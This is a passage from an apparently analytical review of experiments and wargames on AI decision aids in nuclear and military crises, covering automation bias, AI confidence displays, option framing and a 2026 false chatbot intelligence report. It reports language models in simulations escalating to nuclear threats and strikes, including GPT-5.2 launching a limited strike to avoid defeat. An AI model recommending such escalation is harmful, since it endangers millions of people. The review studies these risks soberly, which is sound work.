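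The experiment had no group that worked without the AI throughout, so some of the change may have come from practice. Every participant also saw an AI with the same average confidence. Randomly assigning people to equally accurate AIs that displayed either 60 or 95 percent confidence would show whether people follow the AI's confidence or just become surer over time. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites the experiment in calling "confidence transfer" a robust mechanism. That seems premature, because the task was low-stakes and the experiment lacked this comparison.

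### What explanations add

Explanations could reduce false certainty by letting people check an aid's reasoning, or increase it by making a wrong answer sound convincing. According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, explanations made Israeli personnel less averse to an AI targeting aid and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of its advice. However, such strike decisions often have no agreed right answer to score against.

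Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used puzzles with right answers. In their first experiment, 27 people chose the missing piece of a visual pattern, then saw an AI's answer, then an explanation of it. They could change their own answer after seeing each one.

| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
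| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but not more confident. The explanation then raised their confidence by only a fifth of a point, without improving their accuracy. Measuring confidence alone would have made the explanation look helpful. The explanation always came last, so seeing the puzzle a third time might have raised confidence on its own.

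The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch to a conflicting AI answer. Each extra point of confidence cut the odds of switching by about 42 percent. This fits the Australian finding about people who trust what they see for themselves.

Cohen and colleagues then ran two experiments with 20 people in each group and an AI that was right 60 percent of the time. Some people saw an explanation written by an LLM, and others saw the probability the AI assigned to each answer. The logic questions came from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The accuracy figure for explanations in the visual task is calculated from the other two columns.

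| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted correct AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | Explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic | Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic | Explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Explanations clearly helped with the logic questions, perhaps because readers could check each step against the text. In the visual task, the differences between types of support were not statistically significant, and the probabilities and explanations came from different AI models. Even with the best support, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

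An explanation of a nuclear warning might also help a leader who could check its steps, but there is much less to check in an explanation of an adversary's intentions. The experiments test neither case, but they are a reason not to assume that a fluent explanation makes an aid safer.

### Whether displayed uncertainty restores caution

In the logic task, people who saw probabilities corrected more of the AI's mistakes than those who saw only its answer, but they also accepted fewer of its correct answers, and their overall accuracy was about the same. The groups were so small that this could be chance, but we would expect the same pattern if displaying uncertainty made people more sceptical in general without helping them spot errors.

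Evidence from medicine is consistent with this. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that when an aid for breast cancer diagnosis displayed low confidence, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less often, took longer and performed slightly worse. It also cites research in which pilots were less likely to follow a system blindly if they could see its confidence change in real time. Displaying uncertainty can evidently make people more cautious. A small loss of accuracy might be acceptable when acting on a false alarm could start a nuclear war, but not if the added caution leads officers to reject a correct all-clear.

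The certainty an AI displays can also affect people's confidence in their decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence averaged about 5.88 on a seven-point scale when the AI displayed high certainty and 5.63 when it displayed low certainty. The difference was small but statistically clear. Whether the advice was correct made a smaller difference to confidence, about 0.14 points, and explanations had no detectable effect.

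People don't always follow a confident AI. In a lie-detection study, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), the more confident the AI was that someone was lying, the more participants' ratings differed from its rating. With the less accurate AI, the average difference rose from about 6 points for an indecisive verdict to 40 for a very confident one.

Part of that increase may be arithmetic. Someone who ignores the AI and always answers 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 will be 5 points from an AI that answers 55 and 45 points from one that answers 95. The better evidence is that people differed less from very confident verdicts that someone was truthful than from very confident verdicts that someone was lying, by about 23 points with the less accurate AI. A warning of an attack resembles an accusation, so leaders might resist a very confident warning more than a very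 confident all-clear. But detecting lies is quite unlike detecting an attack, and people may simply dislike calling someone a liar.

Accurately displaying an AI's confidence does not guarantee better decisions either. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which displaying an AI's confidence helped people judge when to trust it but was not enough to improve the decisions they made with it. It also describes a study in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it really was. Exaggerated confidence can help if people would otherwise ignore good advice, but it would push them toward trusting a warning that is wrong ten times out of eleven.

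People might learn to correct for a consistently overconfident aid. *Learning to Trust* (2026) tested this with AI systems that were well calibrated, overconfident, underconfident or more confident when wrong. Participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. A nuclear officer could learn that relationship for routine launches and sensor faults, but not for real attacks.

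## Whether AI advice would push a crisis towards escalation

How much an overconfident AI aid could escalate a crisis depends on how often it recommends a dangerous step and how often people take that step because of the advice. Most of the studies that made headlines measured only the first, by having language models play out a crisis without human players.

### Recommendations and compliance

Suppose an aid recommends a strike in a share *r* of crises. A share *f* of people strike when it does, and a share *g* strike when it recommends waiting. The overall share who strike is then

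*rf* + (1 − *r*)*g*

In Burga's experiment, about 31 percent of people struck when a trusted aid recommended it, and about 9 percent struck without an aid. Burga did not test advice to wait. If 4 percent of people struck after that advice, the overall strike rate would be 0.04 + 0.27*r*, where *r* is the share of crises in which the aid recommended a strike. The aid would then increase strikes only if *r* were more than about 19 percent. But if people ignored advice to wait, 9 percent would still strike after receiving it, and even rare strike recommendations would make strikes more common. An aid that recommended waiting nine times in ten could therefore make strikes less or more common, depending on how people responded to that advice.

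The formula covers a single decision. In a longer crisis the rival reacts to each move, so cautious advice can also end badly.

### People and models in the same game

A 2021 study found nuclear use more likely in wargames with heavy computer automation, according to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, a university AI institute. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in a simulated 14-day crisis with 27 possible actions, from negotiating to starting a war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, sometimes nuclear. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. A government would be unlikely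 to use a model without this training as an adviser.

Rivera's study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have escalated less. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared human and AI players, although their game had no nuclear options and no AI adviser. They recruited 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams as senior US officials advising the president. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group near Taiwan, and someone on one of the boats had fired at a US helicopter.

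On the first move, teams recommended rules for opening fire and decided how far to trust a new AI defence system, which could either choose targets for a human to fire at or fire by itself. The researchers randomly told teams that the system judged threats with either 70–85 or 95–99 percent accuracy, and that its crew had either basic or extensive training. Before the second move, whatever the team had recommended, the system fired on the militia and killed many people. Teams then responded to China, which was either looking for a chance to take control around Taiwan or content to keep things as they were.

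In the wargame, China's posture changed what the experts chose, but the AI's stated accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. If officials treat a system that is wrong one time in four like one that is wrong one time in thirty, making the AI more accurate won't lead them to rely on it more appropriately. The evidence that they do this is weak, because with about 24 teams at each accuracy level, the game could reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more on an evenly split choice (2.8 × √(0.5/24)). The AI was also a weapon defending ships rather than an adviser, and people may think about accuracy differently when a machine advises them.

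Lamparth and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o imitate teams of experts in 80 games for each set-up. The models matched the people in some ways and not in others:

| Model | Actions (of 21) chosen about as often as by people | Aggressive second move after a restrained first one |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams | | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 86% |

On the first move, all three models were more inclined than people to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI system pick targets for a human to fire at. The second-move results look more aggressive, but the "aggressive" category was broad. It included gathering foreign intelligence and a military posture meant to preserve the status quo, while only diplomacy and economic incentives counted as de-escalatory. A model could therefore score as more aggressive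 than people without choosing actions more likely to start a war.

The models were poor at imitating particular kinds of people. The researchers told them that every player was a "strict pacifist" or that every player was an "aggressive sociopath", and neither description significantly changed their choices. The simulated players also rarely disagreed with each other. A leader might ask an AI aid how a rival's cabinet will respond, and if newer models have the same weakness, the leader could get the same forecast for a cautious cabinet as for a reckless one. Margo Cohen's *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (2026) argues that even a model that mirrored human decisions would not capture how weird people are.

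### Twenty-one nuclear crises without people

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the best-known nuclear study of this kind and reported it in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two fictional superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once.

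The models chose from descriptions of 30 actions. Payne gave each action a number, which the models did not see. At 125, a state announces that it is considering nuclear weapons. At 450 it makes a limited nuclear strike, at 850 it threatens the rival's cities, and at 1,000 it launches an all-out nuclear attack.

Press coverage often repeated the figure of 95 percent, but accounts differ on what it counts. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives it both for games in which at least one side made nuclear signals and for games with tactical nuclear use. King's College London's own announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, describes tactical use as less common than threats but also reports it in 95 percent of games.

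The paper reports two figures of 95 percent, each representing 20 of the 21 games. The first is for games in which both sides made nuclear signals; in the other game, only one side did. The second is for games in which at least one side reached 450 or higher, which Payne calls tactical use. Individual models reached that level less often, in 64 to 86 percent of their games, which explains the phrase "less common".

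"Tactical use" is also a misleading name for everything from 450 up, because that range includes threats to destroy cities (850) and a final warning before an all-out strike (950). A game could count as nuclear use even if a model had only made threats. The simulation also represented accidents by randomly turning some nuclear-level moves into more dangerous ones. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of such an accident. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, and it did so once. Some of the crossings of the 450 threshold may also have been accidents.

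A figure per game also says little about how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike when a leader asks for advice. The games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 32 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 9 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, the share of games with at least one would be

1 − 0.91³² ≈ 95 percent

One strike tends to provoke another, so the real choices were not independent. But a model could produce the headline figure while advising against nuclear use most of the time.

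### The effect of a deadline

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Whoever held more territory at the deadline won, but half of these twelve games ended well before it because one side had already gained a decisive lead. The table shows the average number of the actions each model chose. In the last column, a positive number means rivals escalated further than the model had forecast.

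| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | −6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | −55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | +43 |

Only GPT-5.2 changed much when games had a deadline. It reached 450 in one of six cases without a deadline and in all eight with one, counting each side of a game it played against itself as a separate case. If deadlines made no difference, chance would produce a split that lopsided about three times in a thousand. In one game, GPT-5.2's reasoning on the last turn was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat. The model then launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

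The games with deadlines also used different stories, which is a bigger worry than chance. In one, the leader was told that an enemy nuclear strike was imminent and that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". In another, the leader was told that all options had to be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. The games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. He reports that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the imminent-strike story when it had no enforced deadline, which suggests that the deadline itself mattered. But none of the tournament's nine open-ended games used that story. Running every story both with and without a deadline would settle the matter cheaply, since no people have to be recruited.

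If deadlines do make AI aids recommend strikes more often, this would compound the effect of time pressure on people, who followed more faulty advice when hurried in the medical puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues. If a deadline doubled both how often an aid recommended a strike and how often people followed that recommendation, it would quadruple the number of strikes made on the aid's advice.

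The forecast errors also matter for advice, because an aid might only predict the rival's next move and leave the response to the leader. Gemini tended to overpredict escalation, which could frighten a leader into acting first. GPT-5.2 underpredicted it, which could leave a leader unprepared. However, the models were predicting the moves of other language models, and nobody knows whether they would err in the same direction about human leaders.

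### Training data or the rules of the game

Panda and Reddie, who both study nuclear crises with wargames, argue that games between language models rest on a category error, because a wargame exists to show how people reason under pressure and a game without people can't do that. They are right that Payne's results are poor evidence of how a human president would behave. Their objection is weaker when the question is about advice, because an aid built on a language model would give a language model's advice. Data on how models reason are therefore what is needed to estimate the first of the two quantities, though they don't measure the second.

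Panda and Reddie also offer an explanation for the escalation. Language models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than backing down or accepting defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so models can't learn from those discussions. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie present it as informed reasoning and did not test it.

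In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) replied with a different explanation and a small experiment. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a preset list.

| Version | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Players set their own goals | Nuclear demonstrations, but no war |
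| Red also gets new tactical nuclear weapons | No war and no demonstrations |
| Red is told to resolve the dispute on its own terms | Nuclear use |

League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objectives a game sets rather than from a model's disposition. But they ran each version only a few times and say they can't rule out the training explanation. Suppose they ran the second and third versions three times each, and nuclear use occurred in all three runs of the third and none of the second. Even if the objective made no difference, there would be a one in twenty chance that the three runs with nuclear use were all runs of the third version. They also can't tell whether the missing objectives or the free-form moves explain why their first two versions escalated so much less than Payne's games.

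The rules of Payne's simulation give their idea some support. Territory generally went to whichever side had escalated further that turn. Threats against cities counted for less until one side had reached 450, so the rules rewarded a first nuclear strike. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, but never did. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, but a concession would usually have meant losing territory.

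The game that Lamparth and colleagues ran offers a hint of the same thing. Giving GPT-3.5 the president's three priorities made it 17 percentage points more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, with a margin of error of about 10 points, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. The two higher-ranked priorities were to protect American lives and ships. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not become more likely to fire, but they became less likely to choose the rule of holding fire unless fired upon.

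Both explanations could be true. Training may teach a model that nuclear threats are a normal way to get results, and an objective may give it a reason to use them. RLHF could also affect how far a model escalates. Payne suspects it made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until defeat looked certain. Panda and Reddie reverse this hypothesis, describing it as if RLHF produced the escalation. GPT-4-Base, which had no RLHF and escalated most in Rivera's study, fits Payne's version better, although one model is weak evidence.

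If objectives cause most of the escalation, officials can reduce it by changing their instructions to the AI system. But leaders in a crisis nearly always have a goal. Kennedy wanted the missiles out of Cuba, and would not have asked an aid to explore the situation without that goal. League and Dawson's third version, which ended in nuclear use, may therefore be the closest to how a government would consult an AI system.

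### When the model was the cautious one

A game at George Mason University in December 2023 had the opposite result from the headline studies. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes the game, in which nine people and GPT-4 separately played the same committee of senior US officials. The scenario was modified from the Stanford crisis game that Lamparth and colleagues had used. A US destroyer had broken down near Taiwan, and Chinese vessels were harassing it. University staff played China against each committee over three turns.

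The people were consistently more aggressive than GPT-4. They authorised lethal force if the navy needed it to reach the destroyer, ordered a cyber operation against Chinese jamming, sent warships to escort merchant vessels through the strait and imposed massive sanctions. GPT-4's responses instructed the navy to avoid offensive action and relied on diplomacy, limited sanctions and better cyber defences. Neither committee recommended a nuclear strike, although tactical and strategic strikes were among the options.

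China invaded two small Taiwanese islands in the game against GPT-4 but backed down in the game against human players. The staff playing China had read the model's caution as a lack of commitment to Taiwan. On this evidence, an aid that always advises restraint could encourage a rival to attack. The human players had made a similar decision not to defend those islands, but their tougher signals seem to have concealed it.

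This was only one game, however, and a different group of nine people might have been more cautious than GPT-4. The staff playing China were Americans who had overheard some of the human committee's discussions, which may have influenced their response. Jaffer and Jones acknowledge these problems and the lack of a robust control. GPT-4 also did not answer some of the questions it was asked, which would be a serious fault in an adviser.

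*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes another game the university ran, in November 2025, in which fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers faced a version of ChatGPT acting as Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The AI blocked a Norwegian inspection with armed coast guard vessels, banned some oil exports and staged media footage, but it never made a nuclear threat. Its instructions included a penalty for escalation, which probably encouraged this restraint, but there was no second game without the penalty to show how much difference it made.

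Specialists on Russia thought the AI was too measured. They said real Russian leaders take more risks and are more sensitive to humiliation. A decision aid that predicted Russia's moves in the same way might reassure a Western leader who had good reason to worry. Instructions that make a model less warlike could therefore make its forecasts less accurate if its designers also apply them to how it predicts an enemy's behaviour.

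CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* tested language models, without human decision-makers, on 400 scenarios and more than 60,000 questions and answers. Some widely used models were markedly more likely than others to recommend escalation. All of them were more likely to recommend it to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. In a crisis over Taiwan, the same model might therefore advise Washington to press harder and Beijing to hold back. Yet the models also showed a strong preference for cooperation, particularly in American and British foreign policy.

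These differences make it risky to generalise from any one model, and newer models have replaced all of those in the games described here. Because models differ, governments could test several on the same crises before choosing one, as CSIS recommends. The test would need an agreed standard for when escalation is the right advice, because the model that escalates least is not always the best adviser.

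### What happens when people hear the advice

There is much less evidence on the second quantity, how readily officials would accept AI advice. After the 2023 George Mason game, the human players looked at ideas that GPT-4 had raised and they had missed, such as plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid, and a public communications campaign. They said they would probably have considered such ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI copilot had suggested them during the game. This is a small sign that officials would accept an AI adviser's help, but the players' answers were hypothetical, and accepting a reminder to plan an evacuation is very different from accepting a recommendation to attack. Jaffer and Jones suggest that future games use AI alongside human decision-makers, which would let researchers observe how people respond to both kinds of advice.

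The few exercises that have given people an AI adviser in a crisis suggest that it has modest effects. In Christopher Whyte's simulations, professionals with an AI aid behaved much as they did in a traditional crisis, and experts in the Taiwan blockade workshop treated their imaginary assistant as one more source of advice. Neither exercise compared an aid that recommended escalation with one that recommended restraint.

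People can also value an AI system's advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), an experiment unrelated to crises, participants decided how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how they split the money. However, people presumably already know how generous they want to be. Advice should matter more when it supplies a fact the decision-maker lacks, as when a leader can't tell whether missiles are coming.

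Whether an AI aid increases escalation also depends on what its advice replaces. Burga's participants struck more often with a trusted aid than with no advice. The national security experts surveyed by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg were less willing to use force when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. The same official could respond in both ways. If so, an aid that replaced an analyst and recommended strikes as often as the analyst did might lead to fewer strikes. An aid that recommended strikes no analyst would have suggested could lead to more.

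## What hypothetical choices can show about a real launch decision

A participant who strikes after a false warning in these experiments harms nobody and loses nothing, while a president who did so could kill millions of people. Participants also had no real network of advisers to call, and none had years of experience relying on their aid. Sceptics therefore doubt the experiments' external validity, which is how far a result holds for other people, tasks and settings.

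| | In the experiments | In a real launch decision |
|---|---|---|
| People | Mostly the public, with some cadets, officers, experts and legislators | One leader, a few advisers and the officers who pass on the warning |
| Task | Judging a fixed list of indicators, a picture or a short story | Judging reports that keep changing, some from secret sources |
| Stakes | Often a small payment or course credit | Possibly millions of deaths, including the leader's own family |
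| Setting | Alone at a screen, or a few hours in a game | A command centre or an aircraft, perhaps after days without much sleep |
| Experience with the aid | A few practice rounds, or none | Perhaps years of routine use |
| Outcome measured | A choice on a form, a rating or an estimate | An order that other people have to carry out |

Someone who ticks "strike" on a form might still hesitate to give the order to an officer, and advisers could raise doubts before anyone carried it out. But other differences between the experiments and a real crisis make a launch more likely, so the experiments don't necessarily exaggerate the danger.

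### Why real deference could be weaker or stronger

Officials who know that a mistake could start a nuclear war might check a warning far more carefully than someone taking an online survey. They may also be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons, as the officers and strategists in Logan's surveys were.

Having several advisers could also help. Suppose a false AI warning persuades each adviser 30 percent of the time, and the leader launches only if three advisers agree. If they judge the warning independently, it persuades all three only 2.7 percent of the time (0.3³). But if they all read the same summary and persuade one another, that share could approach 30 percent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* includes a proposal to require wide consultation before any nuclear use that isn't urgent. Consultation would protect a leader best if the advisers had different sources, and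 the proposal would not cover a decision that has to be made in minutes.

People may also defer more in a real crisis, because stress and exhaustion make checking harder. Unlike Burga's aid, a real one might combine hundreds of sources, too many for any human to go through in time.

Years of use could also make officers less likely to check an AI's output. Defense One (2026) describes research from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, in which people using LLMs spent less and less time scrutinising the results. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". The finding is about LLM users in general, not officers, and their mistakes may have had only minor consequences.

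Long-standing trust in an aid and data that leaders can't check may mostly affect what they believe, while reluctance to use nuclear weapons may mostly affect whether they launch. Real leaders might therefore believe an aid more readily than Burga's participants did and still launch less often, though nobody has tested this.

### The Nuclear Biscuit simulation

The Nuclear Biscuit, Weiner and Kütt's virtual-reality simulation of a president facing an incoming nuclear strike, addresses part of the sceptics' objection by making the setting more realistic, though it did not test an AI aid. *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes an alarm sounding and a voice telling the participant, who plays the president, of a national emergency. In a secure facility, a clock then counts down from 15 minutes. The president chooses between retaliatory strikes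 that would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, an article from IFSH, Kütt's research institute in Hamburg.

*Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's summary of an interview with Weiner, reports that two-thirds of participants launched, often escalating the conflict, even when they had heard that the warning was uncertain or might be false. So vivid, realistic surroundings don't reliably make people hold back.

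The difference in launch rates isn't evidence that realism increases launches either, because the participants faced different decisions. Only 9 percent of Burga's participants without an aid launched, but they were deciding whether to strike first in a fairly calm crisis, while the Nuclear Biscuit's participants were responding to a reported attack. To isolate the effect of realism, researchers would have to randomly assign people to either the headset or a written version of the same crisis. Princeton University describes the Nuclear Biscuit project as one experiment and two controlled observations, but its summary doesn't mention such a comparison.

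The published accounts of the results also give little detail and don't quite match. VRScout's *VR Game Lets You Launch (Or Not Launch) A Nuclear Strike* quotes Kütt as saying that "only very few decided not to respond", which is hard to reconcile with a third not launching, unless some people responded in other ways or the two accounts describe different groups. Riles gives the time to decide as about seven minutes instead of 15, perhaps because the briefing takes up the rest. Weiner and Kütt expected to have results in 2024 but don't appear to have published a paper reporting them in full.

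Former officials have found the simulation convincing. Princeton University quotes Richard Burt, once the chief US negotiator in nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union, as saying that people "come out a changed person". But even if a simulation feels real, people may not act as they would in a real crisis. Weiner thinks some participants picked an option just to get the experience over with. A frightened leader might do the same, but a real choice could start a war rather than end the experience.

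### How the list of options changes the choice

Every experiment also gives participants a list of options, and that list can change how many of them choose to strike. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,957 US adults in the autumn of 2024, without an AI aid. Participants read a mock news article about a ground war with Iran that the United States was going to win, but with losses. They then chose between continuing the war and ending it with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city.

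The researchers randomly varied how many American troops would die if the war went on, and whether the strike would kill 100,000 or 2 million civilians. Support for the smaller strike was 13.8 percent when the article gave no number of American deaths and 50 percent when it projected 40,000. That 36-point difference is larger than the 23 points that a trusted AI aid added in Burga's experiment, although the two scenarios are too different for a precise comparison.

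Later in the survey, participants learned that the military had revised its plan and now had two possible targets. They could choose the ground war, the strike killing 100,000 or the strike killing 2 million:

| Strike in the first question | Chose a strike at first | Chose either strike from the longer list |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% |

In the second group, about one in five people who had first chosen the ground war switched to the smaller strike. One called it "kind of like a bargain".

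Part of the 12-point rise is not bias. Someone can consistently accept a strike that kills 100,000 people and reject one that kills 2 million, and would switch when the smaller strike became available. In the first group, 32.2 percent chose a strike from the same final list, so this kind of switching would account for a rise of roughly 5 points from the initial 27.6 percent. The other 8 points, with a margin of error of about 4, seem to come from having seen the more destructive strike first.

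Leaving out an option can affect people's choices as much as adding one. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a survey experiment in which Weiner found that more people declined to launch when "don't launch" was on the list. Many of those who took that option would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. If the Nuclear Biscuit listed only strikes, some of its participants may have launched because "don't launch" wasn't listed. The survey study was still a manuscript in February 2026.

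An AI aid that lists responses could therefore steer a leader who doesn't trust it at all. If it offered a small, a medium and a large strike, the small one might look moderate, and measures of trust or of the weight people give to an estimate would not detect this effect. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente propose listing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strikes and in the same format. This change would be simple to make to an AI aid and easy to test.

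*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* also reports that participants with the most punitive views on questions such as the death penalty were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those with the least punitive views. A survey average may therefore be a poor guide to a launch decision that depends on one president, who could be at either end of that range.

### Whether wargames predict better than surveys

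Rautenbach argues that wargames have more external validity than surveys or interviews because players compete with an opponent and face the consequences of their earlier moves. Rautenbach cites scholars who found that people in wargames behave more like their real counterparts, and others who think a game engages the brain in ways closer to real experience.

Wargames plausibly show more than surveys about a real launch decision, particularly in crises that last several days, because a survey can't show how someone reacts after their own mistake has made things worse. But nobody can check this, because no real launch decision has been made with an AI aid. The consequences in a game are also imaginary, so a player might escalate out of curiosity or because the session is about to end.

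Rautenbach cites Proud Prophet, a 1983 US wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, as an example of a game's value. It shocked its players and contributed to a shift in US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. A single game can be persuasive, but without other games to compare with Proud Prophet, nobody could tell whether the exchange resulted from the strategy or from those particular players.

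Games also need far more people for the same precision. Suppose researchers recruit 580 people, the number in Schneider and colleagues' cyber-nuclear game. In a survey with two groups of 290, the standard error of the difference on an evenly split choice is about 4.2 percentage points. The same people formed 115 teams in the game, which gives a standard error of about 9.3 points. Adding the error that comes from a lack of realism, or bias, gives

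typical error = √(bias² + standard error²)

If a lack of realism makes the game's estimate wrong by 5 points, its typical error is √(5² + 9.3²), or about 10.6 points. The survey's typical error would be larger only if its bias were more than about 9.7 points. The survey's bias could well be that large, but nobody knows the size of either bias. Teams also make the decisions in the game, whereas in the United States the president alone can order a launch.

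Rautenbach calls for experimental wargames, which address the problem of small samples by simplifying the rules so that researchers can run a game dozens or hundreds of times. This seems the best available compromise, but each simplification removes some of the realism that made a game preferable to a survey.

Comparing each group with itself can also reveal more from a few players. In the workshop that added AI warnings about bias, every group played the same crisis in all three rounds. Pogrebna describes the prototype that the European Leadership Network, a London-based security network, used there. The network calls it a digital twin, a simulation built to mirror a real decision process.

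If teams' choices in two rounds have a correlation of *r*, playing every team under both conditions requires only

(1 − *r*) / 2

times as many teams as giving each condition to half of them. With a correlation of 0.6, that is a fifth as many. The workshop could not fully benefit from this because its rounds came in a fixed order. Randomising the order would help. But a team that has already played a crisis can't be surprised by it again, and surprise is a large part of what makes a false alarm dangerous.

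The organisers wanted participants to reflect on bias, not to measure the software's accuracy. One participant said "the AI gave us confidence", while others complained that they didn't know what it was optimising for. Several trusted the procedural safeguards in nuclear command to prevent miscalculation. A real case in 2026 shows how late such checks can come, although it did not involve nuclear command or a launch decision.

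### The false report about a Chinese ship

During the war with Iran in the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the case that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), relying on four people familiar with the episode. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's account.

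An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. The analyst also used AI to help write this up as an ordinary report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and stopped the operation. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

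Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls this an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who knew the conclusion came from a chatbot, better than the people who prepared the boarding. The report's familiar format apparently made the conclusion look like conventional intelligence, so readers may have thought they were trusting a colleague.

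The analyst's error may not have been specific to AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, who co-wrote the cyber-nuclear wargame study and once worked as an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from. Her concern is reasonable, but one incident can't show how much more often such errors happen with AI, because there is no count of similar errors by analysts working without it.

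CNN's sources credit officials with catching the mistake, but Keating points out that outsiders don't know how they discovered it. If a routine check caught it, the safeguards worked, though alarmingly late. If one official happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through. The officials also had time to look at the evidence before anyone boarded the ship. Leaders might not have that time during a missile attack.

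The case shows that a false AI-assisted finding can lead a real military to launch aircraft. It doesn't show how often this happens, because officials may quietly catch many such errors earlier, and unnoticed errors go unreported. An anonymous source said the episode "almost started a war", but that is a judgement about what would have followed a boarding that never took place. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

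Explanations of single incidents can also change. After a US missile hit an Iranian school early in the same war, many critics blamed AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed human error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* then summarised a Los Angeles Times report that investigators had found two main failures. Someone had missed an analyst's note, and military computer systems had not shared data. In October 2026 Keating still described the role of the Maven targeting system as an open question. CNN's account of the ship could also change as more evidence comes out.

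### Direction, size and mechanism

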